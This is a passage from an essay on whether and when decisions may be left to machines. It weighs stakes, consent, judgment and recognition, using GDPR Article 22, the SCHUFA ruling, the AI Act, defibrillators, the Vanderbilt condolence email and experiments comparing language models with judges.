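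Small decisions can also add up, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. His example is software that sets prices so that certain groups consistently pay more. Suppose a shop charges one household 2% extra on a weekly bill of €100. Few people would demand a human decision over €2, yet the household loses €104 a year, and more if other shops do the same. Anyone who assesses the stakes of each decision separately will miss the cumulative loss.

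The second question, whose stakes they are, matters because consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's permission. For consent to count, the person must know roughly what she is agreeing to and be able to refuse without losing something she badly needs. The owner of a robot vacuum meets both conditions, since she knows roughly what it does and could use a broom instead. A loan applicant who ticks a box accepting automated processing may meet neither, especially if every other lender uses similar software.

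Consent also covers only the risks to the person who gives it. The owner can accept the risk that her vacuum's camera will leak pictures of her, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of her guests.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law comes close to codifying this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has "legal" or "similarly significant" effects on them.

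"Solely" excludes any decision in which a person is meaningfully involved, such as a loan that a bank employee grants or refuses with an algorithm's help. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, warns that the risk of discrimination is often much the same in such cases, because people may simply follow the computer. (Whether human reviewers do better than that is a question for later.)

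A spam filter decides by itself but falls outside Article 22 because its effects are usually too small, even if it occasionally hides a job offer. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a housing benefit. "Similarly significant" extends the rule to decisions that don't change a person's rights but still affect her seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Under European regulators' guidance, the person's circumstances also matter. An advertisement rarely has a significant effect, but a stream of advertisements for high-interest loans might if the advertiser targets someone already in financial difficulty.

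There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. Only the second exception doesn't depend on something the person has agreed to, because a legislature has decided on everybody's behalf.

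So far this matches the stakes view almost exactly, with a threshold for how much is at stake and an exception for consent. The safeguards fit less well, because they give the person rights she would not have if her consent settled the matter. Even when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

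One explanation is that lawmakers distrusted the consent people were likely to give. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) says the GDPR reflects scepticism about "take it or leave it" consent and requires consent comparable in quality to consent to medical treatment. Another explanation is that agreeing to a procedure does not mean agreeing to every result it may produce. A person can freely choose a bank that automates its decisions and still have good reason to complain when it confuses her with a bankrupt person of the same name.

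### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 applies to whoever makes the decision, and in lending it isn't always obvious who that is. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that only the lender had made a decision.

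The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The EU court worried that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made the decision, or from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

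The judges thus looked for the stage that determined the outcome, even though another company formally refused the applicant. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. That matters because many applicants never learn that a machine decided their case and so can't object.

### Proposals to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new version would set out when organisations may make automated decisions, rather than give people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

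EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. Taken literally, the first change is smaller than that suggests, because "forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions, although a judge might resolve a doubtful case differently under each. The second change could have a much larger effect. A clerk could decide nearly any loan application, so a strict reader of "necessary" might conclude that a bank never needs a machine to decide one alone. The Commission's wording would have ruled out that reading.

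The member states objected, and the Council of the EU's compromise text of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject". It also moved the point about contracts into the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move because he thinks the clarification was the most useful part of the Commission's proposal. He also links the restored wording to the prohibition in principle that the judges endorsed in SCHUFA.

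None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have its position in February 2027. Until the two sides reach a deal, the original Article 22 applies.

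Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default from February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

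A bank in Leeds and a bank in Lyon may therefore owe a refused applicant much the same treatment afterwards. Both countries treat the refusal as a high-stakes decision, but only the bank in Lyon needs one of the three exceptions before its software may refuse anyone.

### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses outright and lists others as high-risk, including systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness, decide eligibility for public benefits or help judges apply the law. An ordinary robot vacuum is not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it, but they don't have to arrange for a person to approve each result.

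Some systems in these fields are exempt from the high-risk rules. A developer can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates. Similar exemptions cover software that improves work a person has finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, so a credit-scoring model can't qualify.

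The exemption is sensible, but it depends on how much the machine contributes to the decision, and even a small contribution can have a large effect on the person. Sorting software might file a tenant's appeal against eviction as a duplicate, so that no official reads it, the deadline passes and she loses her home. The task would be narrow and procedural, but the stakes would be as high as those of many decisions on the list. A developer would have to consider such a case before claiming that the risk was insignificant.

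Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Council adopted the delay on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026), and it has been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

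### Airbags and defibrillators

High stakes do not always call for a person. People generally accept that airbags act without one, even though an airbag that inflates by mistake on a motorway could cause a crash, and one that fails to inflate when needed could result in a death.

An implanted defibrillator suggests that it can be acceptable to leave a person out of a high-stakes decision even when there is time to ask one. The device monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, often after the patient has lost consciousness. If lack of time were the only reason to accept this, a person should be involved whenever there was time. But suppose a cardiologist could review every shock remotely, without delay, and would approve exactly the ones the device was going to give. It is hard to see how this review would help the patient.

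These devices do make mistakes, and the shocks are painful. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, doctors set some of the devices to respond only to heart rhythms above a higher threshold than usual. Compared with conventional settings, this cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about four-fifths and roughly halved the risk of death. So the devices had been making bad decisions in a matter of life and death, and the higher threshold improved those decisions.

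A defender of the stakes view can answer that the patient agreed to the implant and can ask a doctor to switch off the shocks, for instance near the end of life. The case then counts only against the part of the view about how much is at stake. But consent can't explain why the defibrillators in railway stations are acceptable. A bystander attaches the pads to an unconscious stranger. The machine analyses the heart rhythm, and the bystander can't make it deliver a shock unless it detects a rhythm that a shock would help. Letting the machine block a shock that the bystander wants to give still seems entirely acceptable, even though the stranger's life is at stake and the stranger didn't consent.

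The stranger would surely have agreed if anyone had been able to ask, but relying on that changes the view. It would then require only that people have reason to accept the machine, whether or not they actually consent, and many loan applicants would have reason to accept software that was fairer than the bank's staff.

### The letter from Vanderbilt

The letter of condolence poses the opposite problem. In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A few days later an office at Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students about the shooting and the need to look after one another. A line at the end identified the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Students were furious, and the student newspaper, *The Vanderbilt Hustler*, reported the story. An associate dean apologised the next day, and two of the administrators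 responsible stepped back from their duties while the college investigated.

The email put very little at risk by any ordinary measure. It did not deny anyone anything, and its advice was conventional. It was also not solely automated, since staff had asked for the text, adapted it and chosen to send it. If people wanted only human involvement, they should have found this email more acceptable than many loan refusals, which involve less of it.

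Could the stakes have been higher than they look? Students were grieving or frightened, and the email hurt some of them. But the hurt came from learning how the staff had written it. If the students had no reason to mind, the staff could fairly have told them that they were overreacting. If they did have a reason, it is that reason we need to understand, and calling their distress "stakes" doesn't supply it. (One candidate is that the students were owed somebody's own attention.)

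A bulk email to a whole college is less personal than a letter to a widow, and some of the anger may have been about the irony of using a chatbot to praise human connection. But the example still shows that a low-stakes task can be a bad one to hand over.

### Stakes as a reason for care

One way to repair the view is to say that high stakes call for care, and that human involvement is only one way to provide it. Engineers crash-test airbags, and manufacturers recall faulty ones. A bank can audit its software, monitor refusals and correct mistakes quickly. Britain's new rules lean towards this approach. In most cases, they now require safeguards for automated decisions that significantly affect someone, instead of banning them.

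A little arithmetic shows what this involves. Let *m* be the machine's error rate when it works alone, *h* the error rate with a person involved, *L* the loss from each mistake and *c* the cost of the person's time on each case. If nothing else matters, it is worth involving the person when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a machine gets 5% of cases wrong and a person would reduce this to 3%. If a mistake costs €2,000, the person saves an average of €40 per case and is worth employing at €15 per case. If a mistake costs €1, as when a robot vacuum misses a few crumbs, the person saves two cents per case. The stakes view is most sensible in this form, and it explains why people don't supervise robot vacuums.

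If involving the person instead raises the error rate from 3% to 5%, then at €2,000 a mistake, the person costs €15 and adds an average of €40 in losses per decision. At €200,000 a mistake, the added losses average €4,000. Higher stakes magnify the effect of involving a person, whether it is good or bad, so they are a reason to keep the person out when the person makes the decision worse.

The repair therefore makes this view nearly the same as the results view. It gives good advice about testing and supervision, and it easily handles the case of the defibrillator. But it no longer explains why anyone should object to a machine that sentences offenders as accurately and carefully as a good judge, and it does not help with the case of the letter.

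### Stakes that set people against each other

A more ambitious revision of the view counts only decisions that set one person's interests against another's. When an airbag inflates or a defibrillator fires, everyone involved normally wants the same thing, which is also why it was so easy to assume that the unconscious stranger would agree. But a lender and an applicant may want different things, as may a welfare agency and a claimant, or the public and an offender. A person who loses out to another has no such obvious reason to accept the result, so we may owe her a justification.

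But conflicts of interest also arise in harmless cases. A lift that answers the tenth floor first keeps someone on the second floor waiting. That wait is too trivial to matter, so we still need a second condition about how much is at stake. Airbags are a more serious example. Early American models had to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, so they inflated with great force, which endangered other passengers. The US road safety agency attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, and many of the dead were children. In the late 1990s regulators allowed weaker airbags and let some owners have a switch fitted to turn theirs off. They reconsidered the trade-off for everybody at once, and no one suggested having a person decide whether each airbag should inflate.

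Flint's search for lead pipes is an even harder case for this revised view. The model's ranking determined which families waited, so the stakes were high and the families' interests conflicted, yet using the model was right. A defender can reply that people had already settled the conflict by deciding to dig first where lead was most likely, and that the model only estimated where that was.

The reply is a good one, but it implies that a conflict of interests doesn't require a person in each case if people have already settled how to weigh those interests. A bank's staff also do this when they set the lending policy. Unlike the city, which had no stake in which family came first, the bank chose a balance that suits itself. That is a fair complaint about lenders, but it would be just as fair if a clerk applied the policy by hand. It therefore gives the applicant more reason to want a say in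 the policy, or a regulator who limits it, than to want a human to handle the application.

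## The view that judgment must stay with people

A bank's staff can decide in advance how much risk to take on borrowers, because most applications raise the same question. A judge sentencing offenders can decide less in advance, because their circumstances differ more. One burglar may have stolen to pay for drugs and since entered treatment, while another is the only carer for a disabled sister. The law may require the judge to consider such facts without fixing how much weight to give them against the fear of the family whose home was broken into.

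The third answer is that a machine may do tasks settled by a rule or a measurable target, but a person must do those that require weighing competing considerations, because that takes judgment. On this view, a machine may clean a floor, since anyone can check whether the floor is clean, but sentencing must stay with a person.

This view handles two cases that caused trouble for the stakes view. A defibrillator may act alone even though a life depends on it, because its target is clear. A letter of condolence puts little at risk, but a person should write it because no rule settles what to say to a widow. Welfare debts are harder for this view to explain. A wrong debt can ruin someone even when calculating it takes only arithmetic, so defenders of the view have to treat the complaint as one about accuracy.

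Many tasks combine questions that have definite answers with questions that don't. A bank can eventually find out whether a borrower repays, but there is no definite answer to how many good applicants it should turn away to avoid one bad one. Moor thought a computer could show competence even under fuzzy standards, by giving good enough reasons. Defenders of the judgment view deny this and have offered at least three arguments.

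### Weizenbaum on calculating and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum, whose objection to computer judges Moor rejected, came to the subject through ELIZA, an early chatbot he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist. Berry (2023) describes in *The Limits of Computation* how the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, ranked them and turned the sentence into a reply. If someone wrote that "everybody" disliked them, it could ask who in particular they meant. The program understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

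In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated calculation from judgment. A computer that applies logic to a problem carries out "a logical process which could have only one outcome" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that American policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, but he argued that this intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a human being. For example, a judge who sentences a man for stealing food has been hungry and ashamed at some time, if only mildly, while a computer has only other people's descriptions of hunger and shame.

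Moor replied that an outsider can be competent, as a doctor from abroad may be. But the foreign doctor has also been ill and frightened, so the comparison understates how much of an outsider the computer is. It also works best when doctor and patient want the same thing, such as the end of an infection. It is weaker for a sentencing hearing, where part of the task is to work out what matters.

Weizenbaum wavers on how long the ban should last. At one point he reasons that nobody has a way of making computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", a ban that would lapse if someone found a way. To support his stronger claim, that computers always decide on a basis no human should accept, he would need to explain why an alien basis is unacceptable and not merely unfamiliar.

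Weizenbaum feared that a psychotherapy program, even if it "cured" patients, would teach them to see themselves as objects. He compared it to lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders. He may be right, but his objection is about effects on patients and the wider culture. Someone who judges automation by its results could therefore accept it, count the harm among those results, and ask for evidence.

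A later version of the distinction avoids this difficulty. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum contrast judgment with "reckoning", in which values are only fixed inputs, chosen before anyone looks at the case. Someone who judges works out which values are relevant while examining the situation, which takes imagination and empathy. Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials in some countries kept questioning the data and weighing the social costs of each measure, while in others the infection rate and hospital capacity determined the response.

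This distinction is useful, but the governments that relied on the numbers were made up of people. If people can reckon, then keeping a person in charge does not guarantee judgment. And if reckoning means working from fixed values, whether every machine is limited to it depends on facts about machines, not on the definition.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human giving the order each time. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), John Danaher sets out their first attempt:

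1. To exercise moral judgment, a machine would need that judgment in the form of a code, a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can turn moral judgment into such a code.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise has respectable support from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. The first premise is weak because, as Danaher pointed out, a machine can learn from many examples without anyone writing down the principles. This was a possibility in 2015 and is now ordinary practice. Today's language models, for example, can write a tactful letter without having been given a list of rules for tact.

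Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that even if machines came to make decisions as good as a person's, they would not be acting for the right reasons. The three philosophers think this would count against using an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon might still make fewer mistakes than a soldier, both about the facts, such as who is carrying a gun, and in carrying out a decision. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that such a difference could outweigh their objection and justify using the machine.

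A soldier's reasons for killing might matter even when his conduct is lawful. Suppose a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group enlists in a war against a country where they live, and kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Most of us would be appalled to have him in the army, even if he always acted as a decent soldier would. A sociopath who is unmoved by the deaths he causes is disturbing too. Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. To act for a reason, you have to take some fact as counting in favour of what you do, and they hold that a machine lacks the attitudes needed to do that.

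These examples are less similar than they look. The racist acts for a bad reason, whereas the machine acts for none. We may dislike the sociopath mainly because we doubt that he will behave when nobody is watching. It isn't obvious how much unease remains once we assume, as the same-result test requires, that he will.

Landmines are a harder case for this objection. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a more advanced one might recognise children and let them pass. The three philosophers accept that their objection applies only to the advanced mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the benefit of sparing civilians could easily outweigh the objection. Even so, it is odd that a mine should acquire a moral defect by being made able to spare children. Arguably, the reasons that matter are those of the people who lay the mine.

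Young (2022) replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that human soldiers do not always act for good reasons either. The same is true of judges. Suppose a judge who despises a burglar gives him exactly the sentence a fair judge would have given. The burglar may well feel wronged if he finds out, but what wrongs him is the judge's contempt, which software does not have. Anyone who claims that sentencing by software would wrong him too would have to explain why he is entitled to have someone sentence him for good reasons, and not just to the absence of bad ones.

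### Reasonable options and noisy judges

John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law at Oxford, offers a third argument, which concerns the options rather than the mind of the person choosing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he holds that many values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every combination of them. Someone may have good reason to prefer teaching to surgery, but there may be no single best profession for her, only several that are no worse than one another.

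This differs from a tie. If teaching and law were exactly equal for her, an extra €500 a year in law would settle the matter. Usually it doesn't, because the better-paid law job beats the same job at the old salary but still doesn't beat teaching. A system that gives each option a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If law and teaching both score 70, better-paid law scores slightly more than 70 and ranks above teaching.

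Tasioulas thinks that when several options are reasonable, we may have good reason to leave the choice to people, because they express and develop their characters by making it. On this view, two judges can disagree without either being mistaken. For example, if the reasonable sentences for a burglary run from 18 to 30 months, one judge could give 20 months and another 28.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein take nearly the opposite view in *Noise* (2021). Noise is their word for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. They cite a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. In one case the average term was about a year but the longest was 15 years, a gap too wide to defend as reasonable disagreement.

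The three researchers measure the harm with a formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is how far the average judgment lies from the right one, and noise is how widely judgments scatter around their own average. If the right sentence is 24 months and three judges give 12, 24 and 36, the average is correct, so there is no bias. The squared errors are 144, 0 and 144, so the mean squared error is 96, all of it due to noise.

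The formula can only be applied if there is one correct sentence to measure error against. Suppose anything from 18 to 30 months is reasonable and the judges give 18, 24 and 30. With 24 as its target, the formula still gives an average squared error of 24, although on Tasioulas's account no judge erred. He makes the related complaint that *Noise* treats bail as a matter of predicting who will flee or reoffend, when a judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the accused's children.

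But Kahneman and his co-authors still have a strong objection without the word "error". Suppose one burglar gets 30 months and another, who did the same thing in the same circumstances, gets 18. Even if both terms are reasonable, the first burglar serves an extra year only because of which judge was free that morning, and that doesn't justify it.

Tasioulas recognises this demand for equal treatment and does not claim that it must lose to the value of choice.

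In sentencing, equal treatment usually matters more than the judge's self-expression, because the judge's choice shapes someone else's life. Someone who chooses teaching over law is shaping her own life, but a burglar should not have to serve 30 months instead of 18 so that a judge can express herself.

Self-government is a better reason for people to choose sentencing policy than for them to decide each sentence. Citizens can choose among reasonable policies through a legislature, and courts can then apply the chosen policy evenly. That would address much of the complaint about noise. More individual sentences would also follow from rules, and this view allows machines to apply rules.

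Guidelines don't cover every case, though, and relying on one system for the rest can reduce the variety in judges' reasoning. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, warn that AI could anchor judges' decisions to particular legal philosophies. When judges disagree, an appeal court can compare their reasoning and choose the better argument. If every court relies on the same model, the appeal court may have nothing to compare, and every court repeats the model's mistakes.

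### How German and French law draw the line

Germany has written something close to this view into law. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose among permitted actions, as when officials may, but need not, order an owner to demolish an illegal extension. It has a margin of assessment when it must apply a vague standard and courts will only partly review the result, as with many examination marks. Registering a car involves neither, and German law allows it to be fully automated.

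Whether the section allows automation depends on the structure of the law, regardless of how good the machine is. Software that handled illegal extensions more wisely than any official would still be excluded. German lawyers also recognise cases in which discretion shrinks to nothing because only one choice would be lawful, for instance when an extension is about to collapse onto a school. A machine may arguably decide such a case, but only after somebody has used judgment to recognise it.

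German tax law, by contrast, allows the tax office to assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at the individual case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field. This arrangement is modest but clever because taxpayers often know when their returns are unusual, so legislators don't have to predict which ones will be.

France's data protection act of 1978 forbade courts to base a decision that involved assessing human behaviour on an automated profile of someone's personality. The updated rule, in Article 47 of the act, covers automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of a person's personality. It applies only when the court is assessing how someone behaves, so it doesn't cover a program that merely calculates interest on a debt.

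The French rule for courts is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it omits the word "solely", so a French judge may not base a decision even partly on such an evaluation. Wisconsin's supreme court, by contrast, held in 2016 that a judge may consider a computer's risk score as long as it is not "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community (quoted in Huq).

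French public authorities have more freedom than the courts and may automate many individual decisions. In 2018, however, the Constitutional Council ruled that authorities may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. The judges evidently wanted someone in the administration to know what the rules were. That concern is separate from whether a decision requires discretion, and it would be a reason not to use an opaque system even for a task as routine as registering a car.

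### Being judged as an individual

A risk score describes what happened to people who resemble the offender. Many offenders find this insulting, and for the same reason, supporters of the judgment view often demand that courts judge offenders on their own conduct, which they believe only a person can do.

Huq traces the demand to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court applied a similar idea in 2006, when it overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court reasoned that the law treated the people on board as objects. Another source of the demand is the belief that people should not suffer for traits they never chose, such as their age or the district where they grew up.

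Huq replies that human judgment generalises too. Suppose a judge gives an offender probation because he has a steady job and a supportive mother. His job is evidence about his future only because people with jobs reoffend less often, though the judge may feel that she has looked at the man himself. Huq also points out that a machine can use individual evidence if its designers supply it, and that we accept laws on seat belts and vaccination that rest wholly on evidence about populations.

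This refutes the claim that people judge individuals while machines judge groups. A better version of the demand for human judgment concerns which facts a decision may take into account. We might think that a court should consider an offender's past crimes, which he chose to commit, but not his neighbours' crimes, even if those predict his behaviour well. That restriction is sensible, but a designer can build it into software, perhaps more reliably than anyone can impose it on a judge, who will see the offender's address at the top of the file.

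Software has often been unable to notice a relevant fact that nobody listed. A form with 20 boxes has no box for a disabled sister. For most of the history of automation, this was a serious reason to prefer a person, but it is a weaker reason now that a language model can read the sister's letter.

### Language models on the bench

Lawyers have begun to compare such models with human judges in experiments. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that thirty-one American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across four versions of the materials, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Legally, only the precedent should have mattered. It strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy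 did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

In 2026, the same two researchers published a second test, *Silicon Formalism*, about which state's law applied to a car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had already taken part in the original experiment. Some versions of the case supplied a firm rule for choosing between the states, and others supplied a looser standard that requires weighing the states' connections to the accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

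The gap between 100 and 52 supports only a limited conclusion. Under a loose standard, some of what the researchers counted as the judges' failure may be the reasonable disagreement that Tasioulas defends. Both tests also used tidy written files with a correct answer. Nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying, or what to do when the correct answer would be cruel. The tests therefore measured the part of judging closest to calculation, although the looser standard also required some weighing, which the model handled.

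The war crimes experiment is also a problem for the argument from right reasons. When the human judges explained their decisions in writing, they discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's appealing or unappealing character. They had been influenced by something they did not report and perhaps did not notice. Their decisions are therefore poor evidence that people are special because they act on reasons they can state.

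On moral questions without a legal answer, the evidence concerns how good the advice seems. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with the published answers of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings do not prove that the advice was better, since readers can mistake fluency for wisdom, as ELIZA's users did. But anyone who claims that readers can tell a machine's moral advice is hollow has to explain these results.

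### An ability or something more

These results create a problem for defenders of the view. If judgment is an ability, such as noticing what matters in a case and weighing it sensibly, then machines may acquire it, and to some extent they already have. The rule would then be to leave judgment to people only until machines are good enough, which is what Moor said. If judgment is more than an ability, defenders of the view need to explain what else it involves.

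One candidate is experience. Perhaps nobody can properly send a man to prison without some sense of what losing years of one's life is like. This idea is appealing, but it makes the view depend on whether machines are or could become conscious, which nobody knows. The view also has to explain why experience matters when it makes no difference to the sentence. A judge who has sat for 30 years may feel very little when she sentences someone, and we don't treat her sentences as void.

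Authority is a more promising reason to keep judgment with people. When several criminal sentences would be reasonable, the facts and the law do not determine which one to impose, so whoever chooses is exercising power as well as finding an answer. Skill alone does not give anyone the right to exercise that power. Even the best jurist in Lisbon, for example, has no right to sentence people in a Leeds court.

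This would explain why better test scores don't persuade some people. It also passes the same-result test, since two identical sentences can differ in whether anyone had the right to impose them. But the jurist lacks authority only because nobody has appointed her. Moor observed that people can give a computer the power to decide as well as the ability. A parliament could appoint one by law. A defender of the view would have to show that such a law would be wrong even if the computer judged well, and nothing in the idea of judgment shows that.

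## The view that a person affected is owed a person who decides and answers

Suppose a parliament appointed a computer to sentence burglars, and the computer judged well. A burglar could not complain that his sentence was too long, or that the computer had no legal authority to pass it. But he might complain that his fellow citizens had sent him to prison without any of them having thought about him at all.

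The fourth answer to when people may leave a task to a machine gives weight to this complaint. It holds that some tasks are addressed to a person, and that whoever is responsible for such a task owes that person a human being who decides and answers. A criminal sentence and a letter of condolence are both addressed to someone, while sweeping a floor is not. This view explains the anger at Vanderbilt better than the size of the stakes does, because students may have felt that staff owed them their own attention after a shooting. It also explains why people don't mind that airbags and lifts work without a human operator, since neither delivers a verdict or a message to anyone.

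A person affected by a decision may have a claim to recognition, where a person considers her before deciding, and to answerability, where a person explains the decision to her, defends it and corrects it if it is wrong. A bank can provide either without the other. A loan officer might weigh an application carefully and then refuse to discuss it. Another bank might automate every refusal but employ a manager who explains them and corrects mistakes.

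### A diagnosis and a sentence

Tasioulas wants to leave some choices to people because several options are reasonable, but he also has an argument that applies when there is only one correct answer. When software looks for cancer, accuracy may be all that matters, and patients have little reason to care whether a machine or a radiologist made the diagnosis. But when a "robot judge" sentences a criminal, something seems to be missing, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. Tasioulas suggests that this is reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law.

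One reason for the difference may be that a tumour exists whether or not anyone finds it, so a diagnosis can only be right or wrong, while a prison sentence does not exist until a court imposes it. It also expresses condemnation on behalf of the offender's community. An instrument like a thermometer can detect a fever, but it cannot express condemnation.

The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the two cases differ in other ways. A diagnosis helps the patient, who shares the hospital's goal, while a criminal sentence hurts the offender, who usually doesn't share the court's.

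A medal for bravery is addressed to someone but involves no harm and little conflict. Suppose software reads reports of rescues and picks exactly the people a committee would have picked. A woman who pulled a child out of a river receives her medal by post, and nobody has read about what she did. She got the right medal, but it seems to be worth less, because a medal is a way for people to express admiration and nobody admired her. So harm and conflict can't fully explain what is missing when a machine passes sentence.

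### Susienka's argument

Susienka offers the most developed account of what a person loses when a machine decides about her. The argument has five steps:

1. Judges and doctors already have duties to particular people because of their roles.
2. Those people are entitled to recognition respect.
3. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of it.
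4. AI systems cannot bear that weight.
5. So judges and doctors who hand such decisions to AI deny people something they are entitled to, even if the decisions are correct.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term "recognition respect" in 1977 for giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. He contrasted it with esteem, which people earn through their character or achievements. A burglar has the same claim to recognition respect as a judge, even if he deserves very little esteem.

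For Susienka, bearing the moral weight of a decision requires someone to endorse it as right for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for his life, as well as to accept blame if it turns out badly. A judge who merely reads out a computer's sentence has not endorsed it in this way. Susienka adds that such decisions ought not to "leave us cold", and that we would have reason to worry about a judge who felt nothing.

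This last demand may be too strong. A judge who has passed thousands of sentences can understand what two years in prison will do to a man without feeling much about it when passing sentence. If recognition requires emotion, many lawful sentences fail to provide it. More plausibly, recognition requires attention and understanding, which will often lead a decent judge to feel something.

Susienka argues that a correct decision doesn't make up for the loss, because being recognised is different from being treated correctly. Even if a courtroom AI treated all defendants alike, none of them would have stood before someone who saw them as an equal in a vulnerable position. Susienka therefore distinguishes this loss, which arises even when the machine has made no mistake, from the better-known problem of finding someone to blame for a machine's mistakes.

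Suppose a student spends three years on a thesis, and her examiner doesn't read it but gives it the mark that her earlier work predicts. The method is almost always right, and this time it gives the mark the thesis deserves. She still has good reason to be angry, because she wrote the thesis for someone to read and her examiner didn't read it.

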